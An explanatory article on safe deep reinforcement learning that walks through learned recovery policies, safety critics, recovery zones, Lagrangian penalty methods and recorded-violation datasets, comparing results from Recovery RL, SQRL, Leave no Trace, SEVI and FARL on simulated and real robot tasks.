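# Learned recovery policies and recovery zones in deep reinforcement learning

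## Why a learning agent is given a second policy for getting out of danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and these matter much more on a robot than in a video game. Some researchers therefore train two behaviours, or policies, instead of one. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy takes over when the task policy's next move looks too dangerous, steering the agent back to a safer situation. The situations and moves that trigger the handover make up the recovery zone, which the agent usually learns to identify from recordings that include accidents.

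*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives a simulated robot gripper the task of lifting a red block that stands among other blocks. The gripper must not topple any of the others, which means tilting one by 15 degrees or more. The reward is −1 at every step until the gripper lifts the red block, when the reward is 0 and the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. The trained system nudged the red block clear of its neighbours before grasping it. Finding that solution means trying many ways of touching the blocks, some of which knock a block over.

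This reward does not penalise the knocks. An accident also ends the episode, and the formal set-up assigns zero reward to every later step. As written, the reward is therefore higher for a gripper that topples a block on its third step (about −3) than for one that takes twenty steps to complete a clean lift (about −20).

On a real robot, each accident also takes up time. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes this waiting, more than slow data collection, as the bottleneck for many real-world tasks. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to exploration, because an agent that is still learning has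 to act partly at random, and random movements push objects out of reach or drive the arm into them.

Constraint violations are events the agent must avoid, and the training data mark them with a cost of 1. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to be Safe* that learning and safety seem at odds, because an agent has to visit unsafe states to learn to be safe. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their own method cannot avoid a dangerous state until the agent has been in that state or a similar one.

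### States, rewards and values

A Markov decision process describes this problem mathematically. At each step the agent is in a state s (for the gripper, its own position and that of the blocks, or a camera image of them) and picks an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards after discounting, which multiplies each reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

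A value function predicts the return. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′, and E is the average over everything that may happen next. If the value is −1 when the gripper is one step short of the lift, the value one step earlier is −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, and so on backwards. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), training computes the right-hand side with the current network and moves the network's Q(s, a) slightly towards the result. Over many updates, a success or an accident changes the value estimates of the decisions that led to it, step by step backwards.

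The sum does not depend on how the action a was chosen, so off-policy algorithms can improve one policy with transitions that another policy, or a person, produced. A single recorded step can then train two policies, each with its own reward, which is why Eysenbach and colleagues built on algorithms of this type. Off-policy learning also allows training to be split into an offline phase, in which the agent learns from previously recorded transitions, and an online phase, in which it acts and keeps learning.

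A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step alongside the reward. The aim is to maximise the expected return J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) is the expected total cost, usually discounted as well, and d is a limit the designer sets in advance. OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019) proposed this as the standard way to state the problem. In the block task an accident ends the episode, so the total cost of one attempt is 0 or 1, and without discounting its average is the probability of an accident. A limit of 0.05 then allows, on average, one toppled block in twenty attempts.

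### One policy for reward and safety

The simplest way to make such a problem suitable for an ordinary learning algorithm is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward at every violation, so that the agent maximises R − λC. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains worthwhile, and the designer cannot tell from the size of the fine how often the car will crash. When Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a penalty for each of their six simulated tasks, the best value ranged from 20 to 3,000. Part of that spread comes from units, since a reward that measures distance in tens needs a larger penalty than a reward of −1 per step. Still, testing each candidate value takes a separate training run, with its own accidents.

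In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal and colleagues (2018) tested rewards reshaped in this way. The reshaped reward improved learning but did not keep the agent within its bounds. A separate layer that corrected the policy's actions before execution prevented all violations.

Lagrangian methods leave the fine to an automatic rule. The designer chooses the tolerable cost d, and training maximises

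J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, now moves. After each round of policy updates it becomes λ + η(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative, with η a small step size. Costs above the limit raise the price of a violation, and costs below it lower the price. In theory there is a value of λ at which the policy that maximises this combined objective also solves the constrained problem.

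Accidents happen while λ is still approaching that value. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the update rule makes λ a running total of past excess. The total grows while the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks only when the cost has already come back down. The penalty is then too high and the policy becomes overcautious, λ slowly falls, and the violations return. Proofs that the method converges also require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which implies many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke et al. damped the swings by making λ respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the total, as a PID controller does.

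Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still report oscillations and frequent violations with both the classical rule and the PID version, and propose a different controller that cut violations by up to 74 per cent. The starting value of the multiplier λ also matters. In the experiments of *CSPO* (2026), a large value often made a standard Lagrangian agent overly conservative, and a small one could lead to long stretches of violations. Some newer methods give each state its own multiplier, which makes the oscillation worse, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

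*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks to compare the classical rule, the PID rule and a fixed λ chosen from a sweep of 25 values. At the end of training, no method was best across tasks, or even across different cost limits in the same task. In one task, a small robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards, and costs add up over the episode. With a limit of 25, all three methods finished above it on average, at 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. With a limit of 10, the classical rule met the limit, but its return fell from 22.8 to 6.6. Results also varied widely between runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still produce individual agents that exceeded it.

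### Handing over control

Thananjeyan and colleagues split control between two policies. The task policy learns from the reward alone and proposes an action at each step. Before the robot moves, a learned function called the safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the action will lead to a later violation. If the estimate is no higher than a risk threshold, ε_risk, the robot carries out the action. If it is higher, the recovery policy, which is trained only to reduce estimated risk, supplies the action instead, and the step counts as a takeover. The two policies together form the composite policy.

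"Recovery RL: Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Recovery Zones" gives two reasons not to train a single policy for both reward and safety. Exploring for reward conflicts with avoiding danger, so the resulting policy may perform the task poorly. An agent that discovers its constraints by exploring also has to violate them many times. With two policies, each can use a standard algorithm, and the recovery policy can learn in advance from offline data in which a person or a simple script caused violations under supervision. Violations still occur, but earlier and under better control.

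Adding a second policy does not remove the trade-off between reward and safety. If the quick route to a goal runs past a hazard, a careful agent will still score less than a reckless one. In practice, the second policy changes which number the designer has to set. A penalty is in units of reward, so its meaning changes from task to task, whereas ε_risk is close to a probability. Across the six simulated tasks, the best penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000 and the chosen ε_risk from 0.05 to 0.35, although the discount on future violations also needed tuning.

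An agent may not need a second policy to avoid danger. Srinivasan and colleagues use a single policy and block its risky actions. If a sampled action's estimated probability of failure is above a threshold, the system discards it and samples another. This avoids training a second policy, and it works as long as the policy gives some probability to a safe action. But a gripper already pressing on a leaning block may need a movement that the task policy would almost never propose, and a policy trained specifically to reduce risk can help there.

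### Reset policies and computed safety controllers

Eysenbach and colleagues had already trained a second policy alongside the task policy, to undo what the task policy did. The reward of this reset policy is high in states that resemble the starting state, such as standing upright for a walking robot. The two policies take turns, so a person does not have to reset the robot between attempts. The system also uses the reset policy's value function, Q_reset, to decide when to interrupt the task policy. It computes Q_reset for each action that the task policy proposes, and if the value is below a threshold, it cancels the action and starts the reset policy, which the paper calls an early abort. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability of getting back, so the rule blocks actions that the robot probably could not undo. If the reset policy fails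 several times in a row, a person resets the robot, which is called a hard reset.

In simulation, the method learned to push a puck to a goal with half as many hard resets as ordinary training, though somewhat more slowly. With a simulated runner that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets and finished with a substantially higher reward. The method is also appealing because nobody has to write the safety rules. Eysenbach and colleagues note that such rules multiply quickly, since a rule that a robot should not hit itself needs an exception for clapping.

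Most tasks, however, do not need full reversal. A gripper that has nudged the red block clear of the others does not have to push it back to be safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues found it impractical or inefficient to require full reversal, so their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state.

The other ancestor of the learned recovery policy is the safety controller from control engineering, which engineers compute from known dynamics. Given equations for how a system moves, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis finds the states from which some choice of controls keeps the system out of a forbidden region, even under the worst disturbance that the model allows. A learning policy can act freely inside that set of states, but the safety controller overrides it at the edge. Shielding, a related technique, also overrides unsafe actions. These methods can offer guarantees that a learned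 recovery policy lacks, but they need at least an approximate model of the dynamics or an exact statement of the constraints. For a robot that sees its blocks only through a camera, it is often impossible to write either down in terms of the image. Learned recovery policies aim only to keep the probability of a violation low.

### Two meanings of "recovery"

Li and colleagues warn that the word "recovery" can mislead in this field, because many methods given that name actually prevent failures, while true recovery, such as a robot adapting to damage, begins after one. In the set-up of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a violation ends the episode, so the recovery policy never acts after the block has fallen.

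Recovery can mean avoiding a failure or getting out of trouble afterward, and one policy can do both. The reset policy in *Leave no Trace* steps in before an irreversible action, but it also keeps trying after the task policy has got the robot into trouble. On the puck task, allowing it four attempts instead of one cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 and reduced the reward by less than a quarter. For legged robots, getting out of trouble is the more important of the two. A fall often doesn't need to end the episode, and engineers train controllers that get the robot up from the ground.

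## Learning from recorded violations where danger begins

At every step, the safety critic's estimate of risk determines whether the task policy or the recovery policy moves the robot. Recordings mark an accident only at the moment it happens, but a warning comes too late if, for example, a block is already falling. Training therefore has to raise the critic's risk estimates for the moves that led up to each recorded accident.

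Each recorded state has a cost c, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose this binary label because it is easier to provide than a graded score of danger, which the critic learns to estimate. A simulator can compute the label from the exact positions of the blocks, but a real robot needs a way to detect violations. For experiments on a surgical robot arm, they trained a separate neural network to recognise collisions from the arm's sensor readings and joint positions. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used a similar critic for an arm that learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of the motherboard. A person marked the step at which each recorded failure began, and that step and every later one in the recording counted as unsafe.

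### Spreading the cost backwards

The safety critic Q_risk(s, a) estimates the sum of all present and future costs after action a in state s, with each cost multiplied by the risk discount γ_risk once for every step of delay:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γ_risk · c₁ + γ_risk² · c₂ + …]

A violation ends the episode, so at most one cost in this sum is 1. A future in which the violation comes k steps from now contributes γ_risk^k, and a future without a violation contributes 0. The average over possible futures is the discounted probability of a violation, which would be the plain probability if γ_risk were 1.

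Nobody can compute that average directly from a pile of separate transitions, but splitting off the first term gives a rule that needs only one transition at a time. If c is 1 now, the episode is over and the sum is 1. If c is 0, the sum is γ_risk times the same sum started one step later. The two cases together give

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation with the cost in place of the reward and an added factor (1 − c), which removes the future term after a violation. Without that factor, training would add the network's prediction for the next moment to the violation's cost of 1, and the result could exceed 1.

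Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier trained to tell violating states from safe ones can estimate the label of a single step, but not the chance of failing at any later time, which depends on a chain of steps.

Training turns the equation into a squared error. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′, c), it computes a target

y = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q̂(s′, a′)]

and adjusts the network Q̂ to reduce the loss ½ · (Q̂(s, a) − y)². Suppose a recording contains three safe states, A, B and C, followed by a collision with a wall, W. Take γ_risk = 0.8, let the untrained network output 0.1 everywhere, and suppose that each pass through the data moves every estimate exactly to its target. After one pass W stands at 1 and the other three at 0.08. The second pass raises C to 0.8, the third raises B to 0.64, and the fourth raises A to 0.51. Only W ever had a cost of 1. In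 real training the network moves a little at a time and draws transitions in random order, so the spread takes many more updates.

The target y contains the output of the network being trained, so each update also shifts the target, and errors can build on themselves. The usual remedy is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies Q̂(s′, a′). Thananjeyan and colleagues moved each weight of the copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the trained network at every update, so the copy reflected roughly the last 200 updates. In the manipulation tasks they used 0.02 per cent, or roughly 5,000 updates. They also trained two critics and used the higher risk estimate, and they applied a sigmoid to the output to keep it between 0 and 1.

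### SQRL, the earlier safety critic

Srinivasan and colleagues had already published this recursion, the squared-error loss and the target network in Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. In SQRL, the agent first learns the critic while practising an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then moves to the target task, where the critic blocks risky actions and a Lagrangian term in the training objective steers the policy away from proposing them.

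The value of Q_risk depends on what the agent does after action a, so a safety critic always estimates the risk of a particular policy. Srinivasan and colleagues noted that varied data must include reckless behaviour from early in training, which makes a cautious step look dangerous if it comes just before a reckless one. They therefore estimated the risk of the policy as filtered by the critic itself, and trained the critic on a small store of recent attempts. But the early critic rated most actions as likely failures, so filtering with it would have rejected most of the safe ones. As a compromise, they drew the next action a′ in the target from the unfiltered policy.

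During practice, SQRL picks actions whose estimated risk is just under the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. In the target task, if every sampled action is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these actions typically stabilised the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that episode.

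The tests covered three simulated problems. In the first, an agent whose movements were subject to random noise had to cross a narrow bridge between two pits of lava to reach a goal. With SQRL, it fell into the lava in about 1 per cent of attempts while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL, and roughly three times as often with the same learning algorithm without a critic. In the third, a robot hand turning a cube dropped it least often with SQRL, but the unconstrained version eventually turned the cube better.

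Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold throughout training. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right for every state and action it has experienced, that the practice data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every safe state offers at least one safe action. They make these assumptions only for the analysis, and the last one is false wherever dead ends exist.

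### Actions in the zone, and states

Thananjeyan and colleagues define the recovery zone as the set of state-action pairs with

Q_risk(s, a) > ε_risk

and the safe set as all the other pairs.

The zone could also be defined over states alone, using a critic V_risk(s), a simpler variant that the paper discusses. But this critic can trigger recovery only once the agent has reached an unsafe state, whereas a critic that also takes the action as input allows the agent to replace the action that would lead there.

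Suppose a small vehicle drives along a ledge, with γ_risk = 0.8 and ε_risk = 0.3, and the only danger is that it turns outward on the next step and goes straight over the edge. Turning outward then has a risk of 0.8 and driving on has a risk of 0. If the policy turns outward one time in ten, the state's risk is the average, 0.08. That is below the threshold, so a state-based rule does not intervene and the vehicle sometimes falls. A rule based on state-action pairs stops the turn whenever the policy proposes it. If the policy turns outward six times in ten, the state's risk is 0.48, and a state-based rule intervenes even when the policy is about to drive on safely.

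The trained critics in Recovery RL separate actions in this way. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted them for their navigation tasks, the critics estimated a higher risk for moving down than for moving up at points directly above a wall or an obstacle.

### How far from the wall the zone begins

Take an agent that is heading straight for a wall and will hit it in k steps. The wall state has c = 1, so its risk is 1. One step earlier c is 0 and the recursion gives γ_risk · 1, one step before that it gives γ_risk², and so on:

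Q_risk = γ_risk^k

The recovery policy takes over as soon as the risk exceeds ε_risk, so the recovery zone begins at the largest whole number k below ln ε_risk / ln γ_risk. The table gives the risk at each distance for three of the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for their navigation tasks.

| Task and settings (γ_risk, ε_risk) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | Zone begins |
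|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 (0.8, 0.3) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 5 steps out |
| Navigation 2 (0.65, 0.2) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 3 steps out |
| Maze (0.5, 0.15) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2 steps out |

The Maze setting has the lowest threshold and the shortest reach. At γ_risk = 0.5, even a certain collision three steps away scores only 0.13, which is too low to cause a takeover. The short reach may suit a maze, where walls are close on all sides and a longer reach would put much of each corridor in the recovery zone.

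An uncertain collision's score is multiplied by its probability. With Navigation 1's settings, a certain crash five steps away and a 41 per cent chance of a crash on the next step both score 0.33. The threshold of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a crash probability of about 38 per cent on the next step, 59 per cent three steps away and 92 per cent five steps away. Reading ε_risk as a probability becomes accurate only as γ_risk approaches 1.

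These distances also assume that the agent keeps moving towards the wall. The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the composite policy, so its estimates should fall once the recovery policy learns to turn the agent away in time. An accurate critic would then assign a low risk to a move five steps from the wall, and the zone would shrink towards the moves after which even the recovery policy often fails.

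The risk discount thus sets how far ahead the critic can detect danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a higher γ_risk made the estimate rise more gradually as the agent approached an obstacle, allowing earlier detection. When they raised it too far, high estimates spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. The recursion may partly explain this. Among states from which the policy never reaches a violation, it reduces to Q = γ_risk · E[Q′]. If γ_risk is below 1, the only solution is zero, and repeated updates shrink any initial error. If γ_risk equals 1, any constant solves the equation, so an estimate that starts too high may never come down.

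*SEVI* uses the same recursion with γ_risk = 0.99, so at short range its estimate is close to the undiscounted probability of failure. Its thresholds are therefore higher, from 0.44 to 0.65. With the USB task's threshold of 0.65, an action certain to lead to failure would enter the zone 42 steps before the failure, or about four seconds at ten steps per second. Shithil and Liu ran 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task and picked the thresholds that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones. The method also puts an action into the zone when the critic has too little evidence about it.

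*RECREG* (2026), which also trains a task policy and a backup policy, drops the usual discounting of violations. It gives every violation the same cost whenever it occurs, so minimising the expected cost means minimising the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Li and colleagues keep a discount but add up costs over only a small number of steps. They train a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and use it to simulate the task policy's next few moves and sum the predicted costs. In simulated pushing and ball-kicking tasks, they compared this with a critic like the one in Recovery RL. Over a million training steps, that critic led to 92 per cent more failed episodes in the ball-kicking task (1,687 against 879) and 14 to 32 per cent more in the other three. The 14 per cent gap is smaller than the variation between runs of their own method on that task. The two methods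 differ in both the length of the look-ahead and the use of a model to compute it, so the comparison does not show which of these helped.

In the lava task, Srinivasan and colleagues tried two values of the threshold ε_risk with the same movement noise. At 0.05 the agent took the long way around both pits, and at 0.2 it crossed between them, consistently over several trials. With their listed discount γ_risk of 0.65, the estimated risk of a certain fall exceeds the lower threshold up to six steps ahead, compared with three for the higher one. Because this distance depends on both γ_risk and ε_risk, a designer who changes γ_risk usually has to change ε_risk as well.

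A badly chosen discount factor or risk threshold leads to missed dangers or false alarms. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both during the practice phase because tuning them on the target task would be unsafe. In the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, with the discount factor γ_risk fixed, Recovery RL did the task with fairly few violations over a range of thresholds, while methods with a reward penalty were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

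### Causing accidents on purpose

A critic that has never seen a violation (c = 1) has no violation signal to propagate to earlier states, so someone has to supply recordings of violations. An earlier version of the paper by Thananjeyan and colleagues gives the example of a person gently tipping over a glass that an exploring robot might knock off the table. The recordings do not have to show the task being done, and could come from other tasks in the same environment.

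For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues wrote a simple script that placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. They did the same with the surgical robot arm, whose tip had to reach a target without touching red plastic obstacles. For the block tasks, a basic controller guided the gripper towards the red block, and once it was close, the script added random noise to the movements so that a block would probably topple. They write that the recordings should ideally contain many different ways of violating the constraint. The resulting datasets contain very different numbers of accidents.

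| Task | Recorded transitions | Violating states | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze seen through camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction (lifting the red block) | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Surgical robot arm, camera images | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

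In Object Extraction, one recorded transition in 55 has a cost of 1. A random batch of 1,000 contains about 18 such transitions, and the critic has to learn the risk of the rest through the recursion.

A learning agent is more likely to clip a corner while attempting its task than to steer into the nearest obstacle, although deliberate collisions are easy to record. Li and colleagues tried to record the failures that would actually occur. In simulation, they added noise to the actions of a task policy already trained from demonstrations and kept the attempts that failed, which gave 20,000 to 200,000 transitions per task. On a real arm, a person steered the robot by remote control into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet on its own. Each type of recording (task, recovery and failure) took 10 to 20 minutes per task, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes of human effort.

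Collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily help. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), unsupervised methods easily generate plenty, but balancing imperfect attempts at the task against deliberate violations is harder. If the recordings contained only crashes, the critic would have few examples of moves that pass close to an obstacle without harm.

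### What the recordings contribute

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time on Object Extraction to measure how much each mattered. The full system trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on the recordings before the agent starts the task, with 10,000 updates for the critic. Both keep learning from each new step the agent takes, and the original recordings stay in the training data.

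The system did much worse without pretraining, while removing the later updates hurt it far less, so most of the useful knowledge about toppling blocks came from the recordings. The experiment removed pretraining from the critic and the recovery policy together, so it cannot show whether the agent suffered from late warnings by the critic or poor responses by the recovery policy.

The researchers also tried datasets smaller than the standard 20,000 transitions. Results were still good with 1,000, and performance fell significantly only below that. At the same proportion of accidents, 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 violating states. A person could produce that many by hand, which makes the approach plausible for a physical robot. But this task may need fewer examples than others, because the gripper receives exact numerical states and a toppled block looks much the same each time.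 The researchers ran the test only on this task. They used 3,466 violating states for the image-based maze and did not report how many it needed.

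## Recovery policies with and without a model of the environment

When the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is too high, the recovery policy chooses another action. Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. In the model-free version, a neural network outputs an action directly. In the model-based version, the system learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, uses those predictions to compare many action sequences, and carries out the first action of the safest one. Both versions use the safety critic to judge how safe an action is.

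### Following the slope of the critic

The model-free recovery policy π_rec takes in a state and outputs a single action. Training adjusts the network's weights θ so that Q_risk(s, π_rec(s)) falls for the stored states. The critic is itself a neural network, so the training program can calculate how the estimated risk would change if the action changed slightly, and pass that slope back to the weights:

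θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ π_rec(s) · ∇_a Q_risk(s, a), at a = π_rec(s)

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the gripper is pressing on a block and the policy's current output would move the gripper 10 millimetres to the left. If the risk estimate rises by 0.02 for each extra millimetre to the left, the update shifts the output slightly to the right, in this state and in similar ones. The update needs no demonstrations of good recoveries, as long as the critic's gradient with respect to the action points in the right direction.

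The technique comes from DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which usually improves a task policy by adjusting its actions in the direction that raises a reward critic's estimate. The task policy in Recovery RL instead learns with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues left that bonus out of recovery training because they did not want the recovery policy to explore widely. In pretraining, each batch of recordings updates the critic and then the recovery policy. Once the robot is acting, both update on 1,000 stored transitions after every step.

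A policy trained this way inherits the critic's mistakes. The recordings mostly show the agent heading into obstacles, so they contain few of the movements that would take it away from them. If the critic underestimates the risk of one of these unfamiliar movements, training pushes the recovery policy towards it, and nothing corrects the error until the agent tries the movement.

### Planning with the critic as the cost

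The model-based version needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. This model can train on every recorded transition, whether or not the transition contains a violation. For tasks where the agent receives exact coordinates, Thananjeyan and colleagues used PETS, an algorithm that trains five networks to make the same prediction. Each network outputs a range of likely next states instead of a single one. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where there are fewer recorded transitions.

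The planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

E[Q_risk(ŝ_t, a_t) + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + Q_risk(ŝ_{t+H}, a_{t+H})]

where ŝ marks a predicted state and H is the planning horizon. It samples 400 action sequences, predicts the states that each would lead to, adds up the estimated risk along the way and keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals. It then samples 400 new sequences that resemble those 40, and repeats this for five rounds. The robot carries out only the first action of the result. If the task policy's next proposal is also too risky, the planner starts again from the state the robot has actually reached, so prediction errors do not pile up from one step to the next. Engineers call this model predictive control.

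The horizon was 5 steps in Navigation 1 and 2, 10 in the image-based maze, and 15 in the ordinary maze and both block-lifting tasks. At 15 steps, choosing one recovery action takes about 30,000 predicted steps (5 × 400 × 15), while the model-free policy needs a single pass through a small network.

Each term in the sum already estimates the risk of everything that follows, so the sum includes the same accident several times. With Navigation 1's risk discount of 0.8, a plan that runs into a wall three steps later scores about 0.51 + 0.64 + 0.80 + 1 = 2.95. A plan that turns away at the last moment also adds up several high values, so the planner favors plans that turn away earlier. Summing many terms also reduces the effect of a single critic error. If the critic badly underestimates the risk of one move, that error can determine the model-free policy's output, but it changes only one of the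 16 terms in a 15-step plan's score.

### Recovery from camera images

In the image-based maze, the agent sees a picture of the maze but not its coordinates. Predicting whole pictures for thousands of candidate plans would be slow, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first compressed the pictures with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that list.

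The encoder has eight convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image. Four roughly halve its width and height, leaving a grid about a sixteenth as wide and as high as the original. Three further layers convert the grid into a mean and a variance for each latent number, and the system draws the latent state from that distribution. The dynamics model is a small network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the encoder, decoder and dynamics model together, so the latent state must contain enough information to redraw the image and must change predictably when the agent acts.

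To plan a recovery, the system encodes the current image once, applies the dynamics model repeatedly to predict up to ten steps ahead for each candidate action sequence, and scores the predicted states by risk. The critic in these experiments takes images as input, so either the decoder has to turn each predicted latent state back into an image or the critic has to accept latent states. After the first action, the system encodes a new camera image and plans again.

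The model-free version has no autoencoder and makes no predictions. A network with three convolutional layers takes the raw image and outputs the recovery action. The critic has its own three convolutional layers and combines their output with a separate encoding of the action. The recovery policy therefore learns which parts of the image matter from the critic's gradient alone, and the critic learns this from the recorded costs. The networks only have to represent what affects the risk of collision, but they also don't use the many ordinary frames to learn what a wall looks like. The physical surgical robot used only this version, with colour images of 48 by 64 pixels.

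### Where each version did well in Recovery RL

On the three navigation tasks with coordinates and on the image-based maze, the model-free and model-based versions both clearly beat the earlier methods in the ratio of successes to violations. On the two block-lifting tasks, only the model-based version did. The model-free version performed much worse there, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest this is because planning compensates better for errors in the safety critic.

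The suggestion is plausible, and a breakdown of the violations gives it some support, but they did not test it directly. In Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already in control at 95 per cent of the model-free version's violations and 98 per cent of the model-based version's. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. However, the critic may sometimes have detected the danger too late for any policy to prevent a violation, and the breakdown does not separate these cases.

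The researchers tuned the risk discount and threshold separately for each version, so the two also ran with different critics. In Object Extraction, the model-free version used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, and the model-based version used 0.85 and 0.35. If an accident is certain, the recovery policy takes over four steps before it in the model-free version and six steps before it in the model-based one. With the moving obstacle, the distances are six and eight steps. The planner therefore had two more steps to avoid the accident, and some of its advantage may come from the earlier warning.

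The type of task may also matter. In the navigation tasks, a point moves through a plane and avoids a wall by moving away from it. The critic's slope should point that way even if its values are somewhat wrong. Recovery is harder for a gripper among blocks, since pulling back from a leaning block can let it fall. The safe response may take several movements in the right order, which a planner can search for but a single slope may not reveal.

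### Recovery learned from demonstrations

Li and colleagues found the opposite with their system, FARL. When they replaced a learned recovery policy with a planner, failures increased.

FARL estimates risk with a world model made up of an encoder, a dynamics network and several output heads that share the same latent state. Separate heads predict the current step's cost, the reward, the long-run value and an action, and another reconstructs the original state from the latent one. The risk estimate does not use the predicted reward or value, but Li and colleagues kept both in the training objective because they enrich the latent state and stop it from overfitting to the patterns of violations.

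For an action proposed at step t, FARL computes

C_H = E[C(z_t, a_t) + γ_risk · C(z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + γ_risk^H · C(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H})]

where z is a latent state and C is the predicted cost. The encoder converts the current state into z_t, and the cost head scores the proposed action. The dynamics network then predicts z_{t+1}, the decoder turns that back into an ordinary state, and the task policy picks its next action from it. This repeats for H steps. If the total is above a threshold, the recovery policy takes over.

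The simulated actions all come from the task policy, so C_H estimates what would happen without intervention, whereas the critic in Recovery RL accounts for the recovery policy's interventions. C_H also reflects changes to the task policy immediately, because the simulation always runs the latest version, while a critic has to relearn its estimates over successive updates.

Li and colleagues used a script to record 120 recoveries from near-failure states in each simulated task. They trained the recovery policy to copy the recorded actions (behaviour cloning), then improved it with reinforcement learning on the recordings alone. They froze the policy before the robot started practising because failure data were scarce, and found that this made exploration safer. Shithil and Liu also train their recovery policy offline from demonstrations, which a person records by steering the robot.

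Besides the version with a Recovery RL-style critic, Li and colleagues tested one that kept the world model but replaced the recovery policy with a model predictive path integral control (MPPI) planner. The table shows the average number of episodes with a failure over a million training steps and the spread of each average.

| Task | Full FARL | With a Recovery RL style critic | With a planner instead of the recovery policy |
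|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 1,112 ± 180 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 2,023 ± 280 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 3,753 ± 13 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 2,229 ± 727 |

In Bounded Soccer, where the robot kicks a ball that must stay inside a boundary, the planner led to more than twice as many failures as the recovery policy. In Fragile Push Wall the difference was small but clear, at 11 per cent. In the other two tasks the difference was no larger than the spread between runs. The evidence against planning therefore comes mostly from Bounded Soccer.

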